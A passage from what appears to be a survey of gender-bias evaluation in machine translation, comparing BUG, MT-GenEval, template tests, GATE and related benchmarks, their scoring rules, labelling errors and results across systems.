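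| System | Gender gap, WinoMT | Accuracy, WinoMT | Accuracy, Gold BUG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 6.1 | 60.9% | 62.1% | +1.2 |
| Llama 2 chat, bias prompt | 8.4 | 58.8% | 59.8% | +1.0 |
| Google Translate | 11.9 | 57.1% | 62.3% | +5.2 |
| M2M-100 | 19.6 | 51.5% | 60.4% | +8.9 |
| Llama 2 chat | 25.9 | 46.4% | 57.8% | +11.4 |

Systems that favoured men most on WinoMT gained most on Gold BUG, and those that treated women and men almost equally gained almost nothing. Base rates would produce this pattern, and it is better evidence for that explanation than the original comparison. But the biggest gain among all 17 results was 11.4 points, only about half of the 22 points.

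Spanish follows the same pattern except for Google Translate, whose accuracy fell from 70.9% to 47.5%. The drop is probably due more to the scoring than to the translations. If the scoring program classifies every output as masculine or feminine, accuracy always lies between the two F1 scores, but 47.5% is below both of Google's, 62.8 for men and 55.0 for women. The published figures imply that at least 38% of the outputs counted as neither. Long natural sentences can be harder to align and analyse than short constructed ones, so the test may understate accuracy on natural text.

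*How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?* (2022) used a part of BUG with 3,290 women and 3,057 men, which removed most of the difference in gender base rates. Opus-MT was still much more accurate on BUG than on WinoMT in German (70.7% against 60.6%) and Spanish (74.9% against 60.1%), but slightly less accurate in French. M2M-100 was 6.6 points more accurate on BUG in Spanish and about a point less accurate in German and French. Real sentences were therefore easier for some systems and languages even when the numbers of men and women were similar.

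The Spanish results also don't match those of Levy and colleagues, who measured only 63.4% for Opus-MT on full BUG. A system that favours men should do better on the full set than on a balanced one. The 2022 study used different programs to align words and identify their gender, which may explain the reversal. If so, the choice of these programs can affect scores as much as the base rate does.

The most direct test would be to run the same systems, with the same scoring programs, on full BUG and Balanced BUG. Levy and colleagues created both sets but published translation scores only for the full one.

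### The physician who respects her autonomy

In a human check, about 85% of BUG's labels were correct. Levy and colleagues examined 30 errors from a sample of 200 sentences. In two thirds of these errors, the sentence fit the grammatical pattern, but the meaning of another noun showed that the pronoun referred to someone else.

One such sentence begins "A physician who respects her autonomy" and later mentions Ann's right to make a decision, so "her" refers to Ann, the patient. The program instead links "her" to the physician and labels the physician as a woman. That label would be right if the noun were "job" instead of "autonomy", and no purely grammatical pattern can distinguish the two cases.

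About a quarter of the errors were ambiguous sentences. The remaining three involved "his/her" or a pronoun inside a quotation.

These labeling errors can look like gender bias. The sentence doesn't reveal the physician's gender, so a masculine translation is defensible, but the test counts it as turning a woman into a man. If the sentence had "his" instead, referring to a male patient, the same translation would count as correct. A system that defaults to the masculine therefore loses points when a label is wrongly feminine and gains them when it is wrongly masculine.

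The gap appears even if labels for women and men are equally unreliable. Suppose a system gets every correctly labelled case right and uses masculine forms for anyone whose gender is unknown. If 15% of the labels for each gender are on people whose gender is actually unknown, the system scores 100% on men and 85% on women. With the same default and the same share of wrong labels, a system whose true scores are 90% on men and 50% on women would appear to have a gap of 49 points instead of 40. These errors can also inflate the stereotype gap, since a system that uses a masculine form for a physician of unknown gender follows the stereotype. These gaps reflect a real default, but the test counts them as failures to understand a pronoun. Collecting more sentences wouldn't help, because the share of wrong labels would stay the same.

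Feminine labels may be less reliable than masculine ones. One of the ambiguous sentences is "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship". *Hiei* was a Japanese battleship, and English writers often call ships "she" but hardly ever "he". Taking "her" to refer to the captain therefore mislabels some captains as female, while ships rarely cause the opposite error. Medical texts about pregnancy could have a similar effect if a patient's pronoun is linked to the doctor.

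The human-checked data don't settle the question. Levy et al. report no error rates by gender, and the columns they list for the downloadable files include the gender implied by the pronoun but not the annotators' judgments. Feminine cases make up 24.1% of full BUG and 22.3% of Gold BUG. Removing wrong labels would lower the feminine share if more of the feminine labels were wrong, but a difference this small could be chance, and the annotators did not check a simple random sample of the whole set.

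It is unclear whether Gold BUG excludes the errors. Levy and colleagues drew about 1,700 sentences for checking. Removing the errors would leave 85% of those, or about 1,450, but Gold BUG has 1,720. This is worth checking before treating Gold BUG as error-free.

People also sometimes disagree about the right label. Two annotators gave the same answer for 95.5% of 200 sentences. In one sentence, a mother, Charlotte, reports that a dingo had taken a child from "her tent", and the annotators disagreed about whether the tent was Charlotte's or the child's.

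### Sentences with several pronouns

Levy and colleagues found that the stereotype gap is present in sentences with one pronoun and grows with the number of pronouns. In BUG, 35% of sentences have more than one pronoun. WinoMT's short sentences would not reveal this growth, because they are built around a single pronoun.

The suggested reason is that sentences with more pronouns are more complex, so a system is more likely to fall back on a stereotype. This is plausible, but a count of pronouns doesn't distinguish between additional pronouns that have different effects. In "The carpenter said she had finished her work", "her" gives further evidence that the carpenter is a woman. In "The carpenter said she had told him about his mistake", "him" introduces a second person, whom the system has to distinguish from the carpenter.

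Wrong labels may also explain part of the effect. When a sentence mentions several people, the search pattern is more likely to link an occupation to the wrong pronoun, and such errors can inflate the stereotype gap. Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis on carefully verified sentences. They could also add pronouns to written pairs one at a time, which would show whether the pronouns themselves cause the change or just tend to occur in longer, harder sentences.

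The distance between the occupation and its pronoun is a less likely cause of the overall stereotype gap, because it averages 6.4 words in cases that fit a stereotype and 6.3 in those that don't.

### BUG in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still tend to choose WinoMT over BUG. In 2026, *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* listed BUG among the influential English resources but adapted WinoMT for its Basque test. Few studies seem to have used BUG on translation systems that year.

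In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tested ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that its developers trained further for translation. They also edited the model to weaken its associations between occupations and gender while preserving what it had learned from words that state a gender, like "king" and "queen". The table shows the original model and the edited version that preserved the most information about stated gender.

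| Language | Model | Gender gap, WinoMT | Gender gap, BUG | Stereotype gap, WinoMT | Stereotype gap, BUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 3.7 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| German | Edited | −10.1 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 7.7 |
| Czech | Original | 2.1 | 9.2 | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| Czech | Edited | 7.2 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 8.6 |

On WinoMT, the original German model does almost equally well on women and men but relies heavily on stereotypes. On BUG, it relies much less on stereotypes but does far worse on women than on men.

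Part of the difference in the gender gap probably comes from measuring it with F1. A system that gets 80% of women and 80% of men right has no gender gap on a balanced test, but a gap of 19 points on a test with three men for every woman. If the BUG sentences had this ratio, this effect would account for more than half of the 32.5 points. Separate accuracies for women and men would show how much of the gap remains, but Limisiewicz and colleagues don't report them.

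The edited German model's negative score means it did better on women than on men in WinoMT, while BUG still showed a large advantage for men. Different proportions of men and women in the two tests can cause even this reversal. If a model gets 75% of men and 85% of women right, the F1 gap is −2 on a balanced test and +18 on a test with three times as many men as women.

The lower stereotype gap on BUG is harder to explain. Sant and colleagues also found a smaller stereotype gap on Gold BUG than on WinoMT in 16 of 17 comparisons. Real sentences may contain more clues to a person's gender, or WinoMT's unfamiliar constructions may make systems depend more on stereotypes. Comparing the two datasets can't establish which explanation is right, because their sentences also differ in occupations, length and subject matter.

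## MT-GenEval: Wikipedia sentences edited into feminine and masculine pairs

BUG's sentences about women and men differ in much more than gender, so a gap between them is hard to interpret. In *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) removed the other differences by having people rewrite each sentence, taken from Wikipedia, for the other gender. The test, built and released by Amazon's AI researchers, covers translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

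### 300 pairs and 1,100 sentences with context

The first part of MT-GenEval has 300 pairs of sentences. A program selected candidates using a list of gendered English words. Annotators checked them and wrote a counterfactual version of each, changing the gender of everyone mentioned, so only half of the English sentences are natural. In one original, a girl moves to the Midwest, where "she was educated and permanently scarred by dour nuns". In the edited version, the girl becomes a boy and the nuns become monks. Professional translators translated each original from scratch, then changed that translation only where the edited version's gender required it.

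The second part has 1,100 sentences that mention one person by occupation and contain no gendered word. The person's gender appears only in the one or two sentences before. For instance, "Hasanova was the chief brigadier in 1970" follows a sentence saying that "she continued her career" at a factory. The occupations come from the lists of Troles and Schmid. There are 150 sentences about women and 150 about men in typically female occupations, the same numbers for typically male occupations, and 250 of each for neutral ones. These sentences have no counterfactual source, but each has a gender-swapped reference like those in MuST-SHE.

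MT-GenEval has a wide vocabulary for a test of its size. Its development set, which researchers can use for training, contains 1,480 different gendered phrases in French, slightly more than the 1,456 in MuST-SHE.

### What the selection rules remove

Annotators accepted a sentence for the pairs only if it had no first names and no people of different genders. Other sentences would be hard to rewrite. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about Marie Curie would pair a masculine pronoun with a feminine name, and a sentence about a woman and her husband has no simple opposite-gender version. Excluding first names also prevents a system from using the name instead of the pronoun to determine gender.

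But names, spouses and parents make up a large part of biographies. Because everyone in a sentence has the same gender, the pairs also can't be used to test whether a system applies one person's gender to everyone, a shortcut that Saunders and colleagues found on WinoMT.

The sentences in the context part mention exactly one person, so they have the same limitation. A filter based on US and British census data removed common first names, but surnames can also reveal gender. Hasanova is the feminine form of Hasanov, so a system could infer that the brigadier was a woman without seeing the previous sentence.

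Rewriting also introduced errors. One original sentence described a politician, Pekgul, who had trained as a nurse. In the masculine version, an annotator changed "nurse" to "male nurse", although the instructions prohibited this because "nurse" can refer to a man. Currey and colleagues present the edit as a sign of the annotator's bias and warn that other errors may remain. Such an edit would also distort the results, because it puts an extra cue next to the noun in the masculine sentence only. A system would be more likely to get the gender right in that sentence, and the difference would be counted as bias in the system.

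### How a wrong translation can pass

A program scores a translation by comparing the two references and listing the words that occur only in the one with the wrong gender. The translation fails if it contains any of these words and passes otherwise.

In one item from the context part, the previous sentence shows that a librarian is a man. The sentence to be translated begins "The librarian is then run over by a car". The correct reference begins *El bibliotecario es luego atropellado*, and the swapped one begins *La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada*. The wrong words are therefore *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. If the program ignores capital letters, *La* does not count as a wrong word, because both references later include *la biblioteca* (the library).

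A translation can contain neither of the wrong words and still be incorrect. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a stricter rule. The translation must also contain a word that occurs only in the correct reference, here *el*, *bibliotecario* or *atropellado*. The table applies both rules to five possible translations.

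| Translation | Librarian's gender | Original rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| El bibliotecario es luego atropellado por un auto | Right | Pass | Pass |
| La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada por un auto | Wrong | Fail | Fail |
| Una empleada de la biblioteca es luego arrollada por un auto | Wrong | Pass | Fail |
| Luego un auto choca | Missing | Pass | Fail |
| Un empleado de la biblioteca es luego arrollado por un auto | Right | Pass | Fail |

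The third translation changes the man to a woman but passes the original rule because it calls her a library employee and uses a different verb for "run over". The fourth omits the librarian and mentions only a car crashing. The last one is correct but fails the strict rule because its synonyms don't appear in the reference. A good gender-neutral translation would fail the strict rule for the same reason.

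Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested the original rule on extreme cases. An empty output scored 100%, and returning the English text untranslated scored between 90.7% and 100%, depending on the language. They also found that the rule can wrongly fail a translation because of an unrelated word. If the reference for a woman has *du 17 mars* (of 17 March) and a system writes *le 17 mars*, the program can count *le* as a masculine article describing her.

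The choice of rule affects comparisons between systems. Lee and colleagues tested several multilingual systems on the paired sentences. Averaged over the eight languages, NLLB-200 scored 66.4% by the original rule and 57.1% by the strict one, while SMaLL-100, a smaller and weaker system, scored 57.9% and 43.8%. The difference between each system's two scores is the share of its translations that contain no gender-specific word from either reference, 9.3% for NLLB-200 and 14.1% for SMaLL-100. All of these pass the original rule, so the weaker system gets more credit for translations that the program can't reliably assess.

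Currey and colleagues also require both sentences in a pair to pass, a principle that *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* later applied to WinoMT. Lee and colleagues report separate accuracies for women and men, so their percentages are not comparable with scores for whole pairs.

On the context part, the automatic score agrees fairly well with human judgement, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Hindi to 0.89 in Spanish. The score has not been validated on the paired sentences, because the people who judged those translations agreed with each other so rarely that Currey and colleagues considered the judgements unreliable and left the check to future work. They say the task is difficult and annotators would need more training for it.

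### Three commercial systems in 2022

Currey and colleagues tested three unnamed commercial systems. For the context part, two professional translators per language judged whether each system used the right gender in 600 sentences. For the pairs, a program calculated the gender quality gap, which is the BLEU score on the masculine sentences minus the score on the feminine ones. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three systems.

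| Language | Accuracy on context (%) | Quality gap (BLEU points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50.5–51.5 | 0.2–0.4 |
| French | 55.9–56.2 | 9.2–11.0 |
| German | 51.3–54.0 | 12.3–13.0 |
| Hindi | 59.7–61.3 | 6.0–7.5 |
| Italian | 54.9–55.9 | 9.0–9.2 |
| Portuguese | 50.9–52.7 | 12.3–13.2 |
| Russian | 56.9–57.7 | 12.9–15.3 |
| Spanish | 57.0–58.5 | 11.0–11.3 |

The accuracies are close to what a system would get without using the context. A system that always used masculine forms would score 50%, because half the people are women. One that followed occupational stereotypes would also score 50%, because each type of occupation has equal numbers of women and men. This is a strength of the design, since neither bias can be mistaken for use of the context.

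The human judgements on this part also have a weakness. The translators also judged the correct references, without knowing that these were human translations, and their agreement was low in French, Hindi and Russian. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.16 and 0.25. Currey and colleagues suspect that some translators were too strict, and they used the judgements of whichever translator had accepted more of the references. A few disagreements may also explain the low values, because alpha falls sharply when nearly all the answers are the same, as they should be for correct references. On the systems' translations, alpha was at least 0.70 in every language.

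### Why pairs can reveal a difference in quality

MT-GenEval compares feminine and masculine versions of the same sentence, so a difference in translation quality has to come from how the system handles the change of gender, or from a flaw in the rewriting or the references. In Europarl, a lower BLEU score for women could also mean that women had said things that were harder to translate.

MT-GenEval can show such a difference because a system translates both source sentences in a pair, and the two translations can differ anywhere in the sentence. MuST-SHE's swapped references apply to a single translation, so they can't show it. Currey and colleagues give an example from a German system they trained themselves. In the English, someone says they had to repair a relationship because "I wanted my mother back", or "my father" in the other version. The system translated the first as "I took care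 of my mother" and the second as "I wanted my father". Both translations pass the accuracy test because their gender is right, but the one about the mother no longer means what the English does.

The gaps are very large. Currey and colleagues report an average masculine advantage of 9.6 BLEU points and describe Arabic as an exception, but their published results give that average only if Arabic is included. Without Arabic, which has almost no gap, the average is 11.0 points. They don't explain why Arabic differs.

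The gap in BLEU scores partly counts ordinary gender errors again, because translating a woman as a man produces wrong endings that lower the feminine score. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from worse translation of the rest of the sentence. To check for this, a native German speaker read the 50 sentences with the largest masculine advantage and the 50 with the largest feminine advantage. Most differed in quality in parts unrelated to gender, and the differences were much larger where the masculine version was better. This shows that feminine versions can be translated worse beyond the gender errors themselves, but not how often, because the sentences were the most extreme in the set and only one person read them. Recalculating BLEU without the gender-marked words would give an estimate for the whole set.

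The gap also nearly disappears in the systems that Currey and colleagues trained on public data. For German, French and Russian, it ranged from 0.2 points in favour of women to 1.0 in favour of men. These systems translated Wikipedia badly, with BLEU scores between 6.8 and 15.2, so their quality had less room to fall. But nobody has yet explained why the gap differs tenfold between the two groups of systems.

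Replacing BLEU with a newer measure wouldn't necessarily help. Quality-estimation programs score a translation without a reference. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 of them on the part of MT-GenEval that supplies context, but removed the context so that the masculine and feminine references were equally correct. Most programs scored the masculine reference higher, by a small but consistent margin. Such a program could report that a masculine translation is better than a feminine one when the two are equally good.

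The programs also did badly with context. One of them, CometKiwi 22, preferred the wrong gender in 28% of cases when it was given the preceding English text, with slightly fewer errors for women than for men. When it was given a translation of that text instead, its errors fell to 19%, but almost all of the improvement was for men, and its error rate for women was 6.7 times its error rate for men. Choosing the setup with the lower total error rate would therefore mean choosing the more biased one.

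### Balanced training data and a lower score

Currey and colleagues also used MT-GenEval to compare four versions of the same kind of system. Some versions received extra training data with equal numbers of women and men, and some were trained to translate a sentence together with the preceding text. The scores are percentages calculated with the original automatic rule, over single sentences in the context part and over whole pairs in the other part.

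| Version | Context, German | Context, French | Context, Russian | Pairs, German | Pairs, French | Pairs, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.7 | 66.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 79.7 |
| Balanced data | 65.5 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 87.0 |
| Sees context | 73.6 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| Sees context, balanced data | 77.1 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 91.0 |

Balanced data raised the score on pairs by 9.0 points in French and 7.3 in Russian, though not in German. But in systems that weren't given the context, the same data lowered the score on the context part by 0.2 to 1.2 points in all three languages. On that part alone, the balanced data would seem to have made these systems slightly worse.

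Currey and colleagues suggest that the lower score may be a good sign. A system without the context should get about half the sentences right, yet the basic versions scored well above 60%. They may have based gender on other words that tend to appear with women or with men. If balanced data reduces this reliance on stereotypes, accuracy falls because the system gets fewer sentences right without the context.

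This is plausible, but guessing from occupations gains nothing on this part, so the stereotypes would have to concern something else, perhaps a sport, a subject of study or a surname like Hasanova. The drop is also only about 2 to 13 sentences out of 1,100, which could easily be chance.

The scoring rule could also explain results above 50%. Suppose that 30% of a system's translations contain no gender-specific word from either reference, and that it guesses the gender correctly in half of the others. It would score 30 + 35 = 65% without inferring anyone's gender. Systems with such low BLEU scores probably worded many sentences differently from the references, and a change in how often they did so could shift their accuracy by a point. Scoring the same translations by the strict rule would help separate the two explanations, as would using the occupation labels to compare accuracy on people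 who fit a stereotype with accuracy on people who don't.

As expected, the systems that could see the context did better on the examples that include it. Training with context, when combined with balanced data, also helped on the pairs, which is more surprising because the pairs have no context. Currey and colleagues think the extra text may have acted as noise that kept the system from overfitting.

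### Language models with the context in front of them

General-purpose language models can take the preceding sentences as input without special training. Merx and colleagues tested this on the context part with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model well behind the leading models of late 2026. They used the strict rule, and the table gives averages over the eight languages.

| What the model received | Strict accuracy |
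|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 47.0% |
| The sentence and the preceding text | 67.5% |
| The sentence and a brief that the model wrote from the preceding text | 60.7% |
| The sentence and an instruction stating the person's gender | 72.9% |

The preceding context raised accuracy by 20.5 points to 67.5%, so the model clearly used it. Even when the instruction stated the person's gender (last row), accuracy reached only 72.9%, partly because the strict rule marks correct synonyms and neutral wordings as wrong. That makes 72.9% a more practical ceiling than 100%, and by that measure the context supplied about four fifths of the possible gain. With context, scores ranged from 56.8% in Hindi to 76.6% in Spanish.

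We can't use these figures to measure progress since 2022, because people judged the commercial systems, while Gemma was scored with a strict automatic rule. But the use of context has changed. The commercial systems did barely better than a system that ignores context, while Gemma improved a great deal on the same sentences once it had the context.

Gemma still doesn't use every gender cue it receives. In the paired sentences, the English already shows the person's gender, so an instruction repeating it adds no information. Yet adding that instruction raised Gemma's strict accuracy from 59.2% to 65.2%, and its score under the original rule from 72.8% to 79.3%.

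In *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and SalamandraTA, to identify the people in a sentence and the words that reveal their gender before translating. On MT-GenEval, accuracy from English into Spanish rose by 15 points and the gender gap shrank by 27. Mistral, the general-purpose model of the two, gained more.

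### Whole biographies

Google had used Wikipedia differently a year before MT-GenEval. Stella (2021) explains in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* that a system that translates one sentence at a time can lose track of a person introduced earlier in the text. For example, one Spanish sentence might say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the next that she received the Nobel Prize in 1903 and 1911. Because Spanish can leave out the pronoun, a system might write "He received" in the second sentence.

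*Translated Wikipedia Biographies*, a data card by Austermann, Linch and colleagues, lists 138 passages with professional translations into Spanish and German. Each passage is the first 8 to 15 sentences of an article. The passages cover 63 women and 63 men, with one woman and one man for each combination of nine occupations and seven world regions. The other 12 passages describe rock bands or sports teams and are included to catch systems that start adding "he" or "she" where neither belongs.

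The English is unedited apart from minor clean-up. The passages keep people's names, and a system has to follow one person through several sentences, which MT-GenEval's short items test only partly. But the passages about women and men describe different lives, so a gap in scores between them is as hard to interpret as in Europarl. A system may also get Marie Curie's gender right from its training data, without using the passage. The Spanish is less natural than the English because the translators deliberately left out pronouns to make the text useful for testing translation into English.

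Stella reports that models using context made 67% fewer gender errors than earlier models when translating these biographies into English. This is a relative reduction, so the error rate could have fallen from 30% to 10% or from 3% to 1%.

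## Tests in which the source does not reveal gender

When a source sentence such as "The surgeon was late" doesn't reveal gender, no single gender is correct in the translation, so researchers first have to decide what a fair output would be. Biographies seldom raise this problem because they nearly always show whether the subject is a woman or a man.

### One set of outputs, four standards

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, list several ways a system could handle an ambiguous source: show every version, ask the user, decline to choose, or keep the wording neutral. If the system has to choose a gender each time, its output over many translations could be compared with an equal split of feminine and masculine forms, or with the shares of women and men who do the job.

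Suppose a system translates 100 ambiguous sentences about an occupation in which 40% of workers are women. It uses a feminine form in 20 and a masculine form in 80.

| Standard | Fair output | Result for this system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 feminine, 50 masculine | 30 feminine forms too few |
| Workforce shares | 40 feminine, 60 masculine | 20 feminine forms too few |
| Both versions | Two translations of every sentence | 0 of 100 right |
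| Neutral wording | No gendered form | 0 of 100 right |

If women held only 20% of these jobs, the same outputs would meet the workforce standard perfectly and still fail the other three.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues measure deviation from the first two standards with the Gender Probability Difference, which is the observed share of a form minus its reference share. With the workforce as the reference, the difference for feminine forms is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. They also divide the difference by the reference share, which gives −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5 for feminine forms and 0.2 / 0.6 = +0.33 for masculine ones. The same 20 translations count as 50% too few feminine forms or 33% too many masculine ones.

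Neither standard maximises the chance of guessing a particular person's gender correctly. If 60% of the workforce are men, a system that always used the masculine would be right 60% of the time. One that chose at random in proportion to the workforce would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and one that chose each gender with equal probability would be right 50% of the time. Anyone who prefers either random system must value something besides the number of correct guesses, such as how visible women are in the output.

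### Templates

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used the workforce as their standard. They accepted that a translation tool learns from an unequal society, but argued that it should not exaggerate that inequality. They put 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into a simple sentence, such as "he or she is an engineer", in 12 languages that can leave out the gender. In April 2018, Google Translate turned these into English with a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a female one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. They could not identify a pronoun in the rest.

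The table compares some of their occupational groups with the workforce, counting only translations with "he" or "she".

| Occupational group | Women in the workforce | Female share of pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 36.4% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 30.7% |
| Computer and mathematical | 25.5% | 5.9% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| All occupations | 41.3% | 16.6% |

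Overall, Google Translate produced feminine translations far less often than women's share of the workforce would predict, so the job market could not fully explain its masculine default. In construction, though, it produced them four times as often as women's share of the jobs would predict. Prates and colleagues counted only an excess of masculine translations as bias, so the construction result didn't affect their conclusion.

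The results also depended heavily on the source language. For the same occupations, Google used female pronouns in 34.4% of the Finnish sentences, 2.7% of the Turkish ones and none of the Japanese ones. Part of this variation comes from the templates. The Japanese sentence uses a phrase meaning "that person", and the Basque one has no pronoun at all, which helps explain why 58.6% of the Basque translations were neutral. At least one sentence did reveal gender. "She's a nurse" is a correct translation of the Hungarian because the word given for "nurse", *ápolónő*, contains *nő*, which means "woman".

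*On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (Cho et al., 2019) tests 4,236 Korean sentences, which combine each of 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions with two ways of referring to a person and two levels of politeness. Google Translate made the person a woman in 20.3% of the sentences with the informal pronoun *kyay*, and in none of those with the more formal *ku salam*. *Ku salam* means "the person", so Google could easily have kept the English neutral, but it did so in only about 7 of 2,118 sentences.

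Their score, the translation gender bias index (TGBI), prefers neutral wording. For each set of sentences, with shares *w* for women, *m* for men and *n* for neutral translations, it is

P = √(w × m + n)

The TGBI is the average of P over all the sets. A higher value is better, despite the name. P is 1 if every translation is neutral, 0.5 if half are feminine and half masculine, and 0 if they are all feminine or all masculine. The system with 20 feminine and 80 masculine forms would score √0.16, or 0.4. In 2019, Google Translate scored 0.30, and two Korean services, Papago and Kakao, scored 0.25 and 0.12 respectively.

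The formula can give very different systems the same score. A system that made a quarter of its translations neutral and the rest masculine would score √0.25, the same as one that made half feminine and half masculine. Like other counts of feminine forms, the index can also miss stereotyping. Cho and colleagues warn that more feminine output can mean either a weaker masculine default or a stronger stereotype. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends the index when the masculine default is the main risk.

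### Ambiguity in natural sentences

In *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, Gonen and Webster (2020) made the controlled comparisons that templates allow, but with real sentences. They took 29,330 sentences from a careers forum on Reddit and kept the 4,016 that mentioned exactly one person without revealing that person's gender. They then used BERT, a language model that can fill in a missing word, to generate ten replacements for the word describing the person. In one sentence, someone asks about their chances of becoming a counselor. Google Translate translated "counselor" into French as the masculine *conseiller*, but replacing only that word with "nurse" caused it to produce the feminine *infirmière*.

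Changes of gender were rare. Depending on the target language, the program flagged between 592 and 1,012 of 40,160 pairs, or 1.5% to 2.5%, and some of these were false alarms. A system that made everyone masculine would never be flagged, so the low rates aren't evidence that the translations were fair. Among French pairs that didn't change gender, "manager" was masculine 685 times and feminine once.

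The search found words that would not be on a list of occupations. "Fighter" was strongly masculine in all four target languages, and "friends" and "parents" were always masculine where they appeared among the most frequent words. The plurals are weaker evidence of bias because the masculine is the ordinary form for a mixed group. Using real text also revealed a flaw in the method. The French for "victim" is the feminine *la victime* even when the victim is a man, so replacing "expert" with "victim" changes the grammatical gender of the translation even when there is no bias. Gonen and Webster found no reliable dictionary of such words, so people had to remove them by hand.

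In *GATE* (2023), Rarrick, Naik and colleagues judged systems by whether they show both masculine and feminine versions. Translators working for Microsoft collected or wrote about 2,000 English examples for each of Spanish, French and Italian, with a translation for every possible combination of genders. They aimed for variety in grammar and vocabulary, so the examples are harder than typical text, and success rates on them don't estimate success in ordinary use.

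A template with one person and one job can't show how hard this standard is to meet. In "I heard the thief insult his interlocutor", "his" shows that the thief is a man, and the Italian for "I heard" doesn't mark the speaker's gender, so only "interlocutor" needs both a masculine and a feminine version. In "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer", both nouns describe the speaker, so both must change together. In March 2023, Google Translate offered two Spanish versions of this sentence but changed only the word for "lawyer" and kept "nurse" feminine in both.

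Rarrick and colleagues then had people check the output for 200 of the English sentences. When a commercial service offered two Spanish versions, they were correct 96% of the time, but it offered them in only 14% of the cases that needed them. The corresponding figures for Microsoft's own system were 97% and 41%. Both systems did somewhat better on sentences whose speaker would probably know the person's gender, which makes a masculine form harder to defend as generic.

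For translation into English, *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) collects between 1,250 and 1,850 natural sentences from each of Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, and adds neutral versions. One Turkish sentence means that someone asked their sibling whether the sibling would visit. Each of the two people can be "he", "she" or "they" in English, so there are nine correct translations. If the Turkish specifies a sister, only three are correct. Native speakers labelled nouns that specify gender in the source, which would have caught the problem in the Hungarian nurse example.

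GPT-4 was asked to rewrite the translations as all feminine, all masculine or all neutral. When only pronouns had to change and the original used a single gender, it was right 96% to 99% of the time. With gendered nouns such as "sister", accuracy was mostly between 50% and 80%, because the model had to identify which words to leave unchanged. Nearly all of Prates and colleagues' sentences are of the first, easier kind.

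### The case for unambiguous sentences only

All these tests rest on a choice of standard that a critic can reject. Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, avoid the problem by testing only sentences with a right answer. In "My nurse is a good father", the nurse is a man, so a Spanish translation that uses the feminine *enfermera* is wrong, whether one thinks translations should use both genders equally or match labour statistics. A developer can't defend the error as a reasonable guess, and users can ask for a correction without first agreeing on a social ideal. Such tests can also measure stereotyping by comparing translations of sentences about a nurse who is a father with those about a nurse who is a mother.

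Some WinoMT sentences require knowledge of the world to connect the pronoun with the right person. Renduchintala and Williams built a stricter test, using 82 grammar rules to generate up to 1.8 million English sentences in which grammar alone determines the person's gender. They tested four translation models in up to 20 languages. The table shows results for the most accurate model, the larger of two M2M-100 models. "Unclear" means that the program couldn't determine the gender of the translated noun. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when a man has a typically female job and when a woman has a typically male one.

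| Language | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Loss for men | Loss for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74% | 24% | 2% | 13 | 21 |
| German | 73% | 26% | 1% | 13 | 31 |
| Polish | 65% | 33% | 3% | 18 | 35 |
| Spanish | 63% | 20% | 17% | 12 | 27 |
| Urdu | 44% | 34% | 22% | −2 | 1 |

For this model, the loss was larger for women in all 20 languages. There was barely any loss in Urdu, because the model rarely used the feminine for any woman. Renduchintala and Williams also invented occupations such as "nurson" and "plumbervist", which can't have stereotypes of their own. The model still did better when the person was a man, so stereotypes about known jobs can't explain all of its errors.

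The scoring program checks the gender of the noun but not its meaning, so it can accept a wrong translation. One published example of a correct result translates "carpenter" as *carpenteria*, which looks like a misspelling of the Spanish word for carpentry. More importantly, the sentences are as artificial as those in WinoMT, so they don't show how often the error would occur in real text.

A system can pass tests in which the source reveals gender and still translate most people as men when the source does not, as results on the German extension of MuST-SHE showed. Such cases are not rare, since most of the gender tags in gENder-IT were "ambiguous". Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that defaults in these cases misgender people even when no stereotype is involved, and they cite a user study in which non-binary people reported particular harm from misgendering.

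Ambiguous sentences therefore have a place in a measure of bias. But a wrong gender in the translation is better evidence of a defect when the source reveals the gender than an unwelcome distribution of guesses is when it doesn't.

### A good score that hid a bad system

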